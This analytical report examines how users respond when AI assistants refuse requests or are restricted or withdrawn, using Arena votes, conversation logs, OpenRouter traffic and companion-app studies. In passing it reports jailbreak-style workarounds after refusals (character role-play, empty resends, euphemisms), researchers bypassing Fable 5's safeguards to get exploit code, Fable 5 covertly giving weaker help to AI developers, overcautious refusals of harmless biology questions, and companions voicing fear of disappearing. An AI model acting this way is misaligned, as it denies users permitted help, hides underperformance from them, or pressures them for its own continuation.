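Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4.

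Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because people feel judged by them. That may be part of the reason, but the answers they compete against probably differ too. If a model without internet access gives today's gold price, the price is made up, and a user can sensibly prefer another model's refusal. When one model refuses to write a rude joke and another writes it, the user has usually got what they asked for from the second.

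### The subject and the wording

To see whether the subject mattered, Pasch ran the prompts that had received ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. The tool did not flag 70% of them. Many of the unflagged prompts were low-stakes requests, such as light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% when the tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it had not. The win rate was 17% for hate speech and 15% for illegal activity.

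Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the reason for it is obvious. However, these figures do not adjust for whether the other model also refused. If someone asks for help with a crime, both models are likely to refuse, which leaves voters no real answer to choose over a refusal. About half of the votes on refusals about illegal activity were ties, which fits this explanation.

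The figures for sexual prompts are probably wrong, because they exactly match those for violent prompts (5% wins, 57% losses and 38% ties) even though one group has 42 refusals and the other 234. The study is therefore little help in predicting how people react when an assistant declines sexual role-play.

Wording mattered too. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and those one standard deviation more similar to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher. The effect of length is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Pasch appears to have measured the standard deviation across all answers. Most refusals are short, so adding one standard deviation would make a typical refusal several times longer. People may have preferred longer refusals because they are more likely to include an explanation or an alternative.

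An experiment gives better evidence because the researchers controlled the response. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Complying with part of a request cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the response affected reactions far more than the user's motive did. A partial answer should also give people less reason to look elsewhere, though anyone who wanted the missing part still lacks it. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured opinions rather than switching.

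### Strict models leave room for permissive ones

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to study how refusals affect competition between models. They estimated a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options.

Their model has two steps. First, a person decides whether to make a safe request or a risky one, meaning one that an assistant might refuse. Then the person favours the AI model with the best expected answer, allowing for the chance that it will refuse. In simplified form, the second step compares the models on this sum:

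Expected value = (1 − chance of refusal) × value of an answer + chance of refusal × value of a refusal

LSE's repository holds only a summary of the study, which gives the direction of the effects but not their size. In an invented example of how the effects arise, a closed model's answers are worth 10 points, an open model's answers are worth 6, and a refusal is worth nothing. Neither model refuses safe requests. At present the closed model refuses 60% of risky requests and the open model refuses 10%.

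| Request and rules | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 10 | 6 |
| Risky request, present rules | 4 | 5.4 |
| Risky request, both refuse 60% | 4 | 2.4 |
| Risky request, both refuse 10% | 9 | 5.4 |

Kireyev and Vitorino's first finding is that, under the present rules, people prefer the closed model for safe requests and the open one for risky requests, even though the open model's answers are worse. Closed models had larger market shares but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests.

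Second, they find that a uniform moderation policy could strengthen the closed models. In the example, the closed model wins every comparison once both models have the same rules, whether strict or loose. Strict uniform rules also lower the best available value of a risky request from 5.4 to 4, so some people would make a safe request instead.

Kireyev and Vitorino treat this as a trade-off between safety and competition, because the rule that removes the open model's advantage also makes the market more concentrated. The second finding is encouraging about displacement, and it is consistent with evidence from piracy that blocking many sites at once works better than blocking one. But it depends on the rule applying to every model. The open model would still be worth at least 5.4 to anyone with an uncensored version, compared with 4 for the closed model.

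### Choosing an answer is not leaving a service

Both studies rely on Arena, where switching takes no effort because the alternative is already on the screen. Someone using an ordinary chatbot sees only the refusal and has to guess whether another assistant would answer, then open it and perhaps create an account. Many will decide that a joke or a cheat code isn't worth the trouble.

Users can also dislike an assistant's refusals and still prefer it overall. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data, so an assistant could lose nearly every comparison in which it refuses on ethical grounds and still be the best choice for everything else.

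Arena's mix of models is also unusual. By Arena's count, open models made up 40.9% of its leaderboard in April 2025, but hardly anyone in Zou's survey mainly used DeepSeek. Market shares estimated from Arena votes therefore probably exaggerate how readily ordinary people would turn to an open model, since many of them have never used one.

However, people who use companies' own apps may meet more refusals than Arena's users do. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' web apps moderated sensitive prompts more often than their APIs, the interfaces through which other software reaches the same models. Sites that compare models usually rely on APIs.

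### What people do next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, provides the closest evidence on behaviour, using records of real conversations with 15 models on two free chat sites. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, which works like a natural experiment. In one case, ten conversations began with the same request for a synopsis of an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once.

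Kireyev looked at whether the user wrote again after the model's first response. The analysis covered only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. For each refused prompt, a statistical model estimated the chance that the user would have written again if the AI model had answered, based on similar prompts that it did answer. The effect of refusing is then:

Effect = average over refused prompts of (1 if the user wrote again, otherwise 0) − (estimated chance of writing again after an answer)

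For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the estimated chance was 29%. The user didn't write again, so that conversation contributed 0 − 0.29 = −0.29 to the average. A further correction uses the answered conversations to adjust for errors in the estimates.

There was enough data for precise results in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal significantly reduced the share of people who wrote again:

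| Model and user group | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, sample with extra risky prompts | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

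These effects are large for the older GPT-4 models, because only 36% to 41% of people wrote again even when the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered them. In the other six combinations, Kireyev found no clear effect. The two results for GPT-4o come from the same version of the model, so the reaction depends on the users as well as the model. The smaller effects are less certain, and the one for Vicuna-13b was no longer statistically significant when Kireyev used a different program to identify refusals.

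Simply comparing what people do after refusals and after answers would overstate the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to have short conversations anyway. With the model Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only 3 points and was not statistically significant.

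Kireyev also examined what people wrote when they continued after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying, for example by asking it to play a character without rules. After an ordinary answer, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics. Most people who stay therefore first try to get around the refusal on the same service.

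Users can get around some refusals so easily that they don't need an uncensored model. In a sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often wrote what it had just refused to write.

The people who stopped writing are harder to interpret because they may have given up, opened another assistant, or started a new conversation with the same one. Restarting seems to have been common. In the three largest samples from one of the sites, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs of one refused and one answered prompt had both prompts coming from the same internet address. One user asked the same question about a Second World War game twice in a month, dropping the conversation when the model refused and continuing it when the model answered. Kireyev's method counts the refused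 conversation as abandoned, although the person was still using the site.

The fall of 3 to 17 points therefore does not measure how many people leave, because it includes people who stayed with the service and started again, and misses anyone who kept arguing with one assistant while asking another. The records also come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the newest model in the study dates from April 2025.

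Evidence about what people do outside the conversation is mostly anecdotal. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a small pilot study of how people use AI models, describes people responding to inadequate answers of any kind by dropping the task, switching tools, or trying to repair the conversation. One participant gave up on a coding problem because more troubleshooting felt like too much work. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. His customers are already set up to switch models, and his business benefits when they do, so his account is a poor guide to how many other people would switch.

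### Harmless requests refused by mistake

The interruptions Perla described had been a problem since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In tests by The Verge, a technology news site, the model would not explain cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever or how mRNA vaccines work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards broad because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

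The mistakes probably drove away fewer people than flat refusals would have, because the system sent these questions, like those on cybersecurity, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model almost always answered in full, but a biologist paying for the stronger model still had a reason to look for another model.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change reduced these handovers on biology questions by about 85% in the company's own tests. The model still would not help with work that could also serve a weapons programme, such as some virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The 85% figure is a drop in how often the system stepped in, and does not measure how many users had left or came back. Anthropic could learn part of this by comparing people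 who often ask about biology with its other users, before and after the change.

A biologist who switched models because of refusals would not necessarily end up with a less safe one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how often leading models refuse biological research questions. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous questions. Among those nine, refusals of harmless questions ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20, a closed model, to 91% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight one. Someone could therefore switch from an overcautious model to one that refuses fewer harmless questions and still be unable to get help with a weapon. Closed models were stricter overall in Kireyev and Vitorino's data, but these results show that they are not stricter in every field.

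Switching to another well-known assistant helps only if it doesn't wrongly refuse the same request. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that some of the most-used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. A person who wants to write a lawful satire of such a government may therefore be refused by several mainstream assistants, which would give them a much stronger reason to try an uncensored model than a single refusal would.

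At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker help to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. The software developer Simon Willison was among those who criticised this. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison 2026). A safeguard that people don't notice gives them no reason to switch, as with Meta's news block in Canada. But users who can't tell that an answer is deliberately poor may rely on it, and those who find out have a reason to distrust the assistant's other answers.

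## What happened when an AI assistant or model was switched off?

In two well-documented cases, users lost a whole assistant or model rather than a single answer. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, many Italians looked for ways around the block. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, use of GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese model, rose sharply within days. GLM-5.2's release that same week explains the rise better than the withdrawal, which some commentators blamed.

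### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, which gave researchers a comparison group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. They estimated that Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The effect then disappeared, and they found no effect among developers with no listed organisation.

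A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and measures output more broadly. They found no significant change in Italian developers' overall output, so the earlier claim that the ban halved it no longer holds. Less experienced developers did slightly better during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down.

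Both versions of the study contain the same evidence on evasion. They use synthetic control, the method behind the Pornhub estimates, to compare Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. They averaged 21 points higher over the whole working week.

Because people who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, the researchers also counted users of Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from. The number using its ordinary entry points did not change significantly, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

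These figures don't measure how many Italians switched to other AI assistants. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, were still accessible, but they had no data on their use in Italy. Claude and Bard had launched only weeks earlier, so few people would have known them well. Anyone with a VPN could also regain full access to ChatGPT, and so had little reason to try a rival.

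### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere, so users could not get around the shutdown with a VPN. The company had released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. That Friday evening, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

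The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it from another model throughout the withdrawal.

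The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day on tighter terms. A new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also mistakenly blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, customers on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they would have to buy credits to use it.

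Fable 5's users lost much less than Parler's did, because they kept their accounts and access to every other Claude model. They had also been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, which is little time to form a habit. Hobbs and Roberts's reasoning about Instagram in China implies that most of them should have reacted mildly.

Some people felt the loss of Fable 5. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the AI music startup Stems Labs, told the news agency AFP that it had been "a game-changing model" and compared it to a drug. He also called the episode a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative, according to eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

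Measuring how many customers acted on such feelings is harder than it was in Italy, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all customers at once and left no comparison group. The available figures only show what changed over time. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept access, and researchers could have compared them with everyone else.

### Did Anthropic's customers move to GLM?

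The claim that they did comes mainly from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online article that used traffic data from the marketplace OpenRouter. It counted prompt tokens, the text that users and their software send to a model, and left out the text that models write back. These are some of its weekly figures:

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (trillions) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
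| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points after the release week, mainly because the market grew. Its own traffic fell 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the release week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. If its traffic had stayed at 5.95 trillion, its share would still have fallen to 18.6%, so growth elsewhere accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. The article instead concludes that GLM took most of the lost share.

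Anthropic's traffic in late June was also well above its level in the week before Fable 5 came out, which was roughly 4.6 trillion tokens. The simplest explanation is that many people who had tried Fable 5 went back to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, although the weekly totals can't confirm this.

An older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the article's daily figures. The weekly table seems to count only GLM-5.2, because that model's traffic alone comes to about 6.6% of the total in the final week. Counting both models, GLM traffic rose from about 0.4 trillion tokens in the release week to 2.3 trillion in the last week of June. This gain of 1.9 trillion was about six times Anthropic's loss of 0.32 trillion.

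Comparing those two numbers could understate displacement, because Anthropic might have kept growing if Fable 5 had stayed available. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have handled 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, one trillion more than it did. Even if that trillion had all gone to GLM, it would explain only about half of GLM's gain.

There is no reason to think all of Anthropic's lost usage went to GLM. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens a week over the same period, nearly twice what Anthropic lost. A move from Anthropic to OpenAI would fit Lisk's finding that developers mostly replace one closed model with another. MiniMax, a Chinese company with open-weight models, lost about 0.9 trillion tokens a week, far more than Anthropic, although no government had restricted it. Developers who wanted a cheap open model may simply have preferred the new GLM model.

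The percentages are uncertain. The shares of the eight companies in the article's full table add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves no share for GLM-5.1 or Alibaba's widely used Qwen models. The table probably covers only the most-used models. If so, an older Claude model dropping off the list could explain part of a change as small as Anthropic's.

### The rise began with GLM-5.2's release

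The daily figures are stronger evidence against the claim that the withdrawal caused GLM's rise. If developers had turned to GLM because they lost Fable 5, its traffic should have risen by Monday 15 June, the first working day after the withdrawal. It was lower than before:

| Billions of tokens a day | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–12 June (average) | 63 | 0 |
| Saturday 13 June | 42 | 0 |
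| Sunday 14 June | 36 | 0 |
| Monday 15 June | 50 | 0 |
| Tuesday 16 June | 232 | 30 |
| Wednesday 17 June | 346 | 255 |
| Thursday 18 June | 224 | 297 |
| Friday 19 June | 67 | 265 |
| 22–30 June (average) | 30 | 300 |

GLM's traffic jumped on the Tuesday, when its maker, Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.2. *Quantitative Analysis* says the release came one day after the ban, but the dates it gives are four days apart. Oddly, the older model, GLM-5.1, had a brief surge that began with the announcement. Some coding tools may have sent requests to it automatically, or developers may have tried it while they waited for the new model. *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine which.

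Jumps like this are common when a good open model appears. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), describes a repeated pattern on OpenRouter where developers test a new model heavily and use then settles at a higher level. Before GLM-5.2 existed, the lead among open models had already passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later launches had changed it again.

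GLM-5.2 also cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that GLM-5.2 ranked second to Claude Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks. A developer who had lost Fable 5 and cared most about quality could therefore choose Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. GLM-5.2's main attraction was its price, which would have appealed to developers even if Fable 5 had remained available.

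Using GLM-5.2 instead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved less than the difference in price per token, because GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. The saving for a Claude customer was close to the full difference in price, because Opus 4.8 used nearly as many tokens as GLM-5.2.

The withdrawal may still have made the launch bigger. News reports mentioned GLM-5.2 and the ban together, which must have introduced the model to people who had never heard of it. The coding tools Cline and Kilo Code added it on the day it came out, so their users could easily try it. Businesses also had a new reason to keep a second supplier ready, since they had seen a model disappear overnight.

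OpenAI's newest model was also hard to get, because soon after Fable 5 disappeared, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Blocking many piracy sites at once reduced piracy, but these restrictions covered only the newest American models, not Chinese ones. This could have pushed some customers towards GLM-5.2. To measure the effect, a researcher could compare GLM-5.2's first two weeks with those of similar open models released when no American model was restricted.

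### American models were already losing share

AFP's report mentioned the government's restrictions alongside a much larger change, the fall in Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter use from 55% in January to 33% in June. Nearly all of that decline came before the order. *Quantitative Analysis* shows that their share was already 33% in the week before Anthropic released Fable 5.

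Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) puts their share at about 35% in mid-April, two months before the withdrawal. It puts Zhipu's at 6.0%, already close to the 6.7% in late June that supposedly showed the effect of the ban. Codesota may count tokens differently, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

In the last week of June, the three American companies had a 29% share, nearly four points less than at the start of the month. That is roughly the average pace of decline since January. But the decline seems to have slowed between mid-April and early June, so the withdrawal and GLM-5.2's release could each have contributed to June's drop.

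Most of the longer decline was probably due to cost. AFP reported that open models were already attracting customers because closed ones had become expensive to use. Fortune (2026) lists lower prices, the freedom to adapt the models, and more control over company data as the reasons for businesses' growing interest in Chinese models, and switching for any of these reasons is not displacement.

Token counts also make the American companies look weaker than they are. In Codesota's snapshot, Anthropic handled 12.3% of the tokens but received 46.3% of the money, because its average price per million tokens was $7.95, against $1.82 for Zhipu. A developer who moves simple tasks to a cheap model can greatly change the token rankings while still spending most of their budget on Claude. OpenRouter warns in its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) that the counts leave out anyone who buys directly from a model's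 maker.

### What happened after Fable 5 returned?

GLM kept its gains after Fable 5 came back. By late summer, Zhipu's models were handling about 570 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, up from about 330 billion in late June. That was about 7% of OpenRouter's total, so Zhipu had grown roughly as fast as the marketplace. In the week to 15 September, a newer version, GLM 5.3 Flash, was the fourth most-used model, and no Claude model was in the top ten.

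GLM's lasting growth could mean that people who moved to it during the withdrawal liked it and stayed. But most of RedNote's American newcomers left once TikTok was back. If GLM's new traffic had come mainly from people waiting for Fable 5, some of it should have disappeared in July. This argument is weaker because Fable 5 returned on tighter terms, which gave people a reason to stay away. Still, if customers had chosen GLM for its price, we would expect the growth to last.

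Hammond (2026), in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered. In July, its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. This is good evidence that the withdrawal cost Anthropic money. It doesn't show whether customers switched, because a customer who waited for Fable 5 to return would have reduced June's revenue just as much as one who switched.

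Card payments suggest that little of it went to companies selling open models. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* examines card transactions by business customers of Slash, a financial company. Anthropic and OpenAI together received 97.5% of spending on AI platforms in June and 97.8% in July. Anthropic regained first place from OpenAI in July. Some customers may have shifted spending to OpenAI while Fable 5 was gone and shifted it back afterwards, which would be displacement from one closed model to another. But OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic launched the cheaper Opus 5 late that month, so Fable 5's return was not the only change.

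A move to open models can be hard to see in spending data because these models cost so little. If a firm sends a tenth of its work to a model at a tenth of the price, only about 1% of its spending will go to that model.

Counting firms avoids this problem. The payments company Ramp tracks the share of its AI-buying business customers that pay for platforms offering many models, including open and Chinese ones. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, that share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. It grew by about 0.26 percentage points a month in the first half of the year and about 0.3 a month afterwards, so there is no sign of a rush to these platforms after the withdrawal.

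Ramp's measure is imperfect, because the platforms also sell closed models and an existing customer could have used the platforms much more without changing the count. But Ramp's other figures are consistent with it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 points more than in June. Businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American companies. Anthropic's figure rose again in August, to 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

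Few of these businesses used Fable 5 much after it returned. In the following month, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. Analysts and investors told Hammond that this was mainly because Fable 5 was expensive and older models could handle most tasks, with political uncertainty a secondary factor. Fable 5 might have been more popular if its launch had gone smoothly, but most customers could do without it, so its removal was unlikely to send many of them to a rival.

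More recent figures also show OpenRouter customers still paying for Claude. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 27 November Anthropic had 17.0% of spending, the second-largest share among the companies that run models for OpenRouter's users, although it was not in the top 15 by tokens. This share can't be compared directly with the 46.3% that Codesota reported in April, because the November figure leaves out Claude models that run on other companies' systems, such as Amazon's.

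OpenRouter could settle much of this from its existing records by comparing customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who had used only other Claude models. If the first group took up GLM-5.2 much more often in the following weeks, the withdrawal was probably the reason. Early users of a new model like to try new things, so the comparison should also check how quickly both groups had adopted earlier releases.

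## Where do users of AI companions go when features are removed?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, partner or relative. In interviews and online discussions, people who have lost one mostly describe working around the new limits or moving the companion to another commercial service. A few talk of running a model on their own computer. The studies of these accounts show how people move and what gets in their way, but they don't measure how many choose each option.

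Removing features from AI companions could affect many people. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) cites survey evidence that as many as 19% of US adults have used AI for romantic or sexual purposes.

Attachment to an AI companion gives users a stronger reason to look for a replacement when features are removed, but it also makes them harder to satisfy. A programmer who loses a coding model can judge the replacement by whether the code runs, while someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year wants that particular companion back. They can copy old conversations to a new service, but the new model may not draw on them, and its tone and humour will differ.

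*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* argues that stored memories normally discourage people from leaving an assistant. But this effect lasts only until the provider removes or changes the companion, because staying then no longer preserves what the user valued.

### When the app stays but the companion changes

Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after action by Italy's data protection authority. Users kept the app and their companions, but some decided the companion was no longer the same one, according to the research review in *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some described it as "lobotomized".

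Removing a single feature could drive away as many attached users as closing the service would. These users lost only one feature, much as Twitter's users lost one account when Trump was banned, but if the companion now seems like a stranger, they have lost nearly everything the app offered, as Parler's users did.

People may be more likely to move on from an AI companion if they think the loss is permanent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. People who thought they could reverse the change kept trying to repair the companion. One person repeatedly fed saved conversations and letters back into the chatbot, knowing that it would fail again, and described this as an addiction. People who saw the loss as final more often looked back on the relationship, then moved on to another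 companion or to something else.

This suggests that people stay on the old service longer when a restriction is unclear, and either replace the companion or stop when the ending is clear. However, the paper is inconsistent on this. Its text links permanent loss with acceptance, but its summary table lists repeated repair attempts as the usual response to permanent loss too.

The paper also overstates how often people discuss such endings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an AI model to search 307,717 posts and report that more than 80,000 were on the subject. When they read a random sample of 500 posts themselves, only 10% were about endings, which would imply about 31,000 in total. Both totals are counts of posts rather than people, and one unhappy user can post many times.

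### From ChatGPT to other assistants

Many people form these attachments with general assistants rather than companion apps. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) examined 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It found that relationships often began by accident while people were using the chatbot for something else. Coping with model updates was one of the community's six main topics.

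The update that caused the most distress came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people found warm and spontaneous, with GPT-5. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the aftermath between October and December 2025, using interviews with 13 people who had AI companions, 43 survey responses, and 41,867 Reddit posts and comments.

Many interviewees decided to move their companions away from ChatGPT. The paper links six of them to particular destinations:

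| Destination | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Grok | 2 |
| Claude | 1 |
| Gemini | 1 |
| Le Chat, from the French company Mistral | 1 |
| Models run on the user's own computer | 1 |

Five of the six therefore went to a company's assistant. Most people who moved after India banned TikTok, or after Pornhub closed in American states, also went to large, established services. The choice also makes sense for people who had not set out to find a companion app. But six people are too few to establish a pattern, and the destinations differ in strictness. Interviewees praised Grok for having relatively few guardrails, though several disliked its "frat-boy" manner.

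Users who moved usually copied long records of the relationship into the new service, along with the written instructions that shaped the companion's personality. The results were mixed. One person found that the companion said the same things on Grok as on ChatGPT, only less poetically. Another, who moved to Gemini, accepted that the companion would be "a little bit different".

Some chatbots produced messages that encouraged the move. Interviewees described companions that expressed panic or a fear of disappearing, which Lee and colleagues think probably motivated people to act. The person who turned to local models also described such messages. Ordinary refusals don't come with this encouragement, so companion users may be more likely to move than other users of the same assistant.

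Other people stayed with ChatGPT and evaded its limits. They repeated particular phrases to bring back the companion's old manner, or told the chatbot that they knew the relationship was a simulation. One used "glow" in place of "love" to avoid triggering the safeguards. Attachment can also limit which workarounds people will use. One person who moved to Grok refused to use jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, because it felt like hacking the companion.

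Lee and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to end these relationships when they meet obstacles, and question whether guardrails that restrict companionship are the best approach. Their sample provides weak support for the first claim because they recruited mainly through communities for people with AI companions, and someone who gave up after the update had little reason to stay in one. The survey was open to people whose relationships had ended, but this recruitment method may have missed many of them.

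It is also unclear how much of the movement counts as displacement. Tighter safeguards and GPT-5's new personality arrived together, and interviewees complained about both. A person who left because the new model was dull was reacting to a product change rather than to a restriction. The clearest case of displacement is the person who moved to Gemini, who readily switched models when guardrails limited what the companion could do.

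Users differed on whether a companion could move to another model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied #Keep4o, a campaign to save GPT-4o. Its participants saw the companion as inseparable from the model and from OpenAI's systems, so recreating it elsewhere made no sense to them, and they protested instead of leaving. By contrast, many participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study thought of the companion as a character that could run on different models. One had moved a companion from GPT to the companion app Kindroid, and another had partly "reincarnated" one on Gemini.

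The difference may come partly from where the researchers looked, because people who had found a satisfactory replacement had less reason to campaign for GPT-4o's return. But it is also plausible that users move more readily when they are attached to a character, whose description and history they can take to a rival, than when they are attached to the model itself.

ChatGPT could have kept some of these users by offering adults the mature content they wanted. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow such content for adults who verified their age. It abandoned the plan in March 2026, partly because of concerns about AI companionship, according to Lee and colleagues.

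### China's rules on companions

The broadest restriction on companions so far came from China. On 10 April 2026, five state agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. They forbid providers to encourage emotional dependence or to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They also set requirements for data copying, notice before a service closes, and user appeals.

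Several large companies responded by removing "agents", the characters that users had created on general assistants. Specialist companion apps stayed open with new limits. Yuan and colleagues compiled the changes from company notices and news reports:

| Service | Change in summer 2026 | Terms for users |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Removed agents on 30 June | Had to copy conversations beforehand |
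| Doubao (ByteDance) | Removed agents on 15 July | Could view and save histories until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Removed agents by 15 July | Had to export conversations beforehand |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Stayed open | Reminders after two hours; companion chats blocked in the mode for minors |
| Xingye | Stayed open | Minors needed a guardian's details and faced limits from 10 pm to 6 am |
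| Zhumengdao | Stayed open | Announced stronger protection for minors and a review of existing content |

The rules did not require every provider to withdraw its agents, and the researchers do not claim that the rules caused any particular company's decision. Some users suspected that companies were using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service.

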